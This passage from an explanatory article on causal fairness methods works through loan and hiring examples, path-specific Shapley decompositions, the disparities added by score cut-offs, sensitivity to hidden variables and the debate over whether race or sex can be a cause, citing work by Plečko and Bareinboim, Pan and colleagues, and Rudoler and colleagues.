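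The formulas can be applied to Li and colleagues' invented salary figures, in which 60.7% of men and 52.0% of women had low pay. If education is a mediator, this gap of 8.7 percentage points is the sum of a direct part of −7.2 points and an indirect part of +15.9 points. Being a man would then lower the chance of low pay directly but raise it by more through education.

If an analyst classed education as a confounder instead, the formulas would give the same two numbers, but the 15.9 points would count as spurious. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the data. Education obviously doesn't affect a worker's sex, but other variables are harder to classify. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, yet race can affect where people live.

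Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In another of their invented examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. The average direct effect over the whole population is zero. Among women it is between 3 and 4 points, because more of the women are young. The full 20-point effects appear only when each age group is calculated separately.

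Even the right graph doesn't identify the effect on a particular person. An experiment on a classifier can show that it would have approved a certain woman if her file had said "male". Finding out whether it would have approved her if she had been a man all along requires much stronger assumptions, such as the equations in Alvarez and Ruggieri's method.

### Assigning a disparity to individual paths

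The term "indirect" may cover many paths that call for different responses. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) divides a classifier's disparity among individual paths in a causal graph. It includes every collider-free path between the protected attribute and the prediction, so some of the paths may run through confounders.

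Their method hypothetically switches the paths on one at a time. Each path carries a group drawn at random from the population until it is switched on, and then it carries the person's actual group. A path's contribution is the change in the disparity when that path is switched on, averaged over every possible order of switching. This average is called a Shapley value, a term from a method for dividing the gains from cooperation.

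Suppose four fifths of a lender's applicants are privileged. All the privileged applicants have a high income and a permanent job, the unprivileged applicants have neither, and the lender requires both, so the disparity is 1. With only the income path on, privileged applicants pass the job requirement 80% of the time and unprivileged applicants still fail on income, so the disparity is 0.8. Switching on the job path adds the other 0.2. In the opposite order, the job path adds 0.8 and the income path adds 0.2, so each path's contribution, averaged over the two orders, is 0.5. But switching off one path would reduce the disparity by only 0.2, so a path's contribution doesn't predict the effect of switching it off.

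Pan and colleagues applied the method to classifiers trained on three real datasets. The Nutrition dataset comes from a US health survey of 14,704 people, and its classifier predicts who will survive for 15 years. These are some of the largest contributions to the statistical parity gap. Positive values favour men in Adult and white people in the other two datasets.

| Dataset and attribute | What the path passes through | Contribution |
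|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Marital status | 0.116 |
| Adult, sex | Working hours | 0.024 |
| Adult, sex | Marital status, then relationship | −0.031 |
| COMPAS, race | Age | 0.109 |
| COMPAS, race | Prior crimes | 0.066 |
| COMPAS, race | Age, then prior crimes | −0.017 |
| Nutrition, race | Poverty and eligibility for food programmes | 0.032 |
| Nutrition, race | Blood pressure | 0.013 |
| Nutrition, race | Blood cell counts | −0.008 |

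In Adult, the effect through marital status alone is about as large as the sum of all six reported path effects. Removing this path reduced the disparity but also clearly lowered accuracy. In Nutrition, poverty and food programmes also had a small effect through a blood test for inflammation. A method that scores each feature separately can't distinguish this effect from the main one.

On artificial data, where the researchers knew the true contributions, their estimates were usually more accurate than those of an existing method, with errors of 6–10% compared with 7–20%. On the real data, their estimated contributions also came closer to adding up to the whole disparity. Their sum differed from it by 7–10% in Adult and 6–15% in COMPAS, compared with 23–29% and 59–66% for the existing method.

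Path contributions that add up correctly are weak evidence that the causal graph is right. The true graphs for the real datasets are unknown, so the researchers took two from earlier papers and built the COMPAS graph with a search algorithm and their own knowledge. They report that the largest contribution in the COMPAS graph comes from the path from race to age to the prediction. Race doesn't affect a person's age, and Plečko and Bareinboim treat age as a confounder in the same dataset. Reversing the arrow between race and age would leave the sum unchanged but turn the largest contribution from an effect of race into a spurious association.

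Pan and colleagues also used the contributions to choose which paths a fairer classifier should keep. At one setting, their procedure for the Nutrition data kept the paths through poverty and blood cell counts, partly because the second offsets some of the disparity from the first. They accept that this may seem odd and attribute it to measuring disparity with a single number, which lets a classifier score well by balancing one group difference against another.

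### Effects on the label, the score and the decision

So far the loan example has concerned past decisions by loan officers. If the lender trains a classifier with those decisions as labels, the disparity in the classifier's decisions may have different causes from the disparity in the labels.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) show in *Mind the Gap* how much applying a cutoff to a score can widen a disparity. Suppose a company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones, and its data record nothing else about them. The best possible score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

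One method splits the final disparity into the part already present in the outcome and the part added by the cut-off that turns scores into decisions. For each person, the second part depends on the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. Under the standard fairness model, the disparity in the best possible score has the same direct, indirect and spurious parts as the disparity in the outcome it predicts, so any further difference comes from the cut-off.

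In the loan example, the best score is 0.1 plus 0.10 for being privileged, 0.5 for a high income and 0.2 for being over 40. The lender could approve everyone who scores at least 0.5, or lower the cut-off to 0.35.

| Part | Past decisions and average scores | Decisions with a cut-off of 0.5 | Decisions with a cut-off of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.10 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Indirect, through income | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
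| Spurious, through age | 0.05 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves exactly the people with high incomes. Changing an applicant's recorded group would change her score but never the decision, so an auditor who tested only decisions would find no direct effect. If the lender later relaxed its cut-off, that effect would appear and be larger than before.

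The law may allow a company to use a trait that differs between groups if the trait is relevant to the business. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two versions of this exception. The weak version permits a classifier to reproduce the effect of income on the outcome, here 0.20, but doesn't permit the cut-off to add to it. The strong version also permits what the cut-off adds, for a total of 0.40. They argue that regulators need to specify which version applies.

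Their analysis of COMPAS, a system that Florida courts use to predict reoffending, found that race had no statistically detectable direct effect on whether people reoffended, but did have one on the system's predictions. Race's indirect effect was smaller on the predictions than on reoffending.

A "direct" effect of race on the predictions here means only one that doesn't pass through the recorded variables, which were juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the questionnaire behind COMPAS doesn't ask about race. If so, race can affect the score only through the system's other inputs, many of which are missing from the public dataset.

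In the loan example, an auditor with full access to the classifier could measure by experiment how the score responds to group membership (0.10), income (0.5) and age (0.2), and find the age difference (0.25) by counting. Only the effect of group membership on income (0.4) would still depend on assumptions about society. Explaining the loan officers' past decisions, by contrast, requires such assumptions for all the effects.

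*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) also separates the later impact of decisions from the outcome and the prediction, because a refused loan can affect the applicant's income and therefore the next round of data.

### How much an unrecorded variable could change

The standard fairness model assumes that income and approval have no hidden common causes, which is often hard to believe. For example, unrecorded family wealth could help applicants get well-paid jobs and also impress loan officers.

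| Share from wealthy families | Low income | High income | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged | 30% | 80% | 45% |
| Privileged | 10% | 60% | 45% |

If family wealth raises the chance of approval by 0.25, a high income has to raise it by only 0.375 to produce the same data as before. The indirect part is then 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15, and the direct part is also 0.15. The usual formulas would still give 0.20 for the indirect part and 0.10 for the direct part. They understate the direct effect because income is a collider, affected by both group membership and family wealth, so privileged applicants are less likely to have wealthy families than others with the same income.

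Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the same problem with two models, whose indirect effects are 28% and 4%. They state that the two models generate the same data, but the equations as printed don't. For example, among people with X = 0 and W = 0, the outcome occurs in 3% of cases in one model and 23% in the other. The family wealth example shows that the general conclusion is still correct.

Plečko and Bareinboim studied 2018 US census data on government employees, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimated a direct effect of $9,980 (95% confidence interval about ±$1,050). Another $5,126 passed through family status, education and work. The spurious part, from age, race and nationality, was −$1,675. The three parts add up to roughly the total only if the spurious part narrows the gap, but the sign convention in their formula implies that it widens the gap. An analyst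 can also check how strong a hidden variable would have to be to overturn a result like this.

They treat the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment, the legal term for basing a decision on a protected attribute. But the confidence interval covers only chance variation in the sample, not unrecorded factors. Suppose an unrecorded factor, such as experience in a senior role, adds a fixed amount to a person's pay, and that men and women with the same recorded traits differ in how often they have it. The factor would account for the whole direct effect if that amount multiplied by the difference between the shares of these men and women who have it equaled $9,980.

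| Value of the unrecorded factor | Difference needed between men and women |
|---|---|
| $40,000 a year | 25 percentage points |
| $20,000 a year | 50 percentage points |
| $10,000 a year | Almost 100 percentage points |
| $5,000 a year | Impossible |

A single minor omission therefore can't explain the result, but one large omission or several minor ones together might. The calculation also doesn't show whether the unrecorded factor itself results from discrimination. If employers denied women senior roles because they were women, the $9,980 would include an indirect effect of discrimination.

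### Whether race or sex can be a cause

The decomposition compares people with hypothetical versions of themselves in another group, and some critics doubt that this comparison makes sense. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that attributes such as race and sex can't be causes, because nobody could assign them as a treatment in an experiment.

Plečko and Bareinboim agree that no one intends to intervene on a protected attribute, but they reply that the effect still has a clear meaning once someone has specified a causal model. The model gives the calculation a definite answer, but it doesn't explain which change in the world that answer describes. It could be being born into another group, changing group at 30 or having a loan officer misread one's name, which are very different events.

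Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object more fundamentally, arguing that the social category of sex is partly made up of the practices and expectations that causal graphs show as its effects. If being steered away from certain subjects is part of what being a woman means in a particular society, an arrow from sex to choice of department treats part of the category as its effect, but a cause has to be distinct from its effect. The link between C2 gaps and statistical parity raised a similar problem.

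The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggest treating race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour and dialect, some of which researchers can vary. For example, an experimenter can send employers identical applications under different names and measure the effect of the race that the employers perceive. Researchers who take this approach test narrower effects like this one instead of estimating a single effect of race.

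The dispute hardly matters for an experiment on a classifier's inputs, because anyone with access to a file can change the race recorded in it. In the loan example, the dispute mostly concerns the 0.4, the effect of group membership on income. An analyst could avoid the dispute by asking a narrower question, such as how much incomes would change if employers no longer saw applicants' names, but answering that would require different data.

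### Measuring disparities without a causal graph

Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker avoid these problems in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025, revised 2026) by not making causal claims. They ask whether decisions based on a chosen set of features would differ between groups if the decision-maker knew the true relationship between those features and the outcome. They call this data fairness, because it depends on the population that produced the data and not on any particular classifier.

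Let D(x) be the probability of a favourable outcome for people with features x, whichever group they belong to. Their main measure is the average of D(x) in one group minus its average in the other:

E[D(X) | G = 1] − E[D(X) | G = 0].

They contrast this with the average treatment effect, the usual causal measure, which compares the outcomes of people in different groups with the same features:

E[E(Y | G = 1, X)] − E[E(Y | G = 0, X)].

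The two measures quantify different things. If the groups in the loan example are the same size and the features are income and age, the average treatment effect is 0.10 and the measure of data fairness is 0.27. Most of the 0.27 comes from the groups' different incomes and ages. Another 0.02 arises because income and age partly reveal an applicant's group, so D(x) includes some of the officers' preference for privileged applicants.

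An analyst has to estimate D(x), usually with a machine learning model, and errors in that model can bias the result. Rudoler and colleagues correct for this by also estimating π(x), the probability that someone with features x belongs to group 1. They fit both models on one part of the data and use the other part to calculate how far each outcome differs from the predicted D(x). They weight these differences by π(x) and use them to adjust the average for group 1. They adjust the average for group 0 in a similar way.

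The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. Suppose D(x) and π(x) are both too high by 0.1 for everyone, and half the people belong to group 1. Without the correction, that group's average would be wrong by 0.1. With it, the error is about 0.1 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.02. If either model is right, the bias disappears as the sample grows, though a valid confidence interval requires more.

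In simulations, these confidence intervals contained the true value more often than intervals calculated for a single fitted model, and led to fewer false findings of unfairness in the population. The method was less reliable with small samples or badly specified models. Auditing a single classifier is still the right choice when that classifier makes the decisions. But if a lender retrains its classifier every month, an interval for data fairness better indicates whether the disparity will recur.

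The method can also help choose features. In the loan example, removing income would reduce the disparity from 0.27 to about 0.07 but also lower accuracy somewhat. The method wouldn't show whether the income difference came from discrimination by employers, because the measured disparity would be 0.27 in either case.
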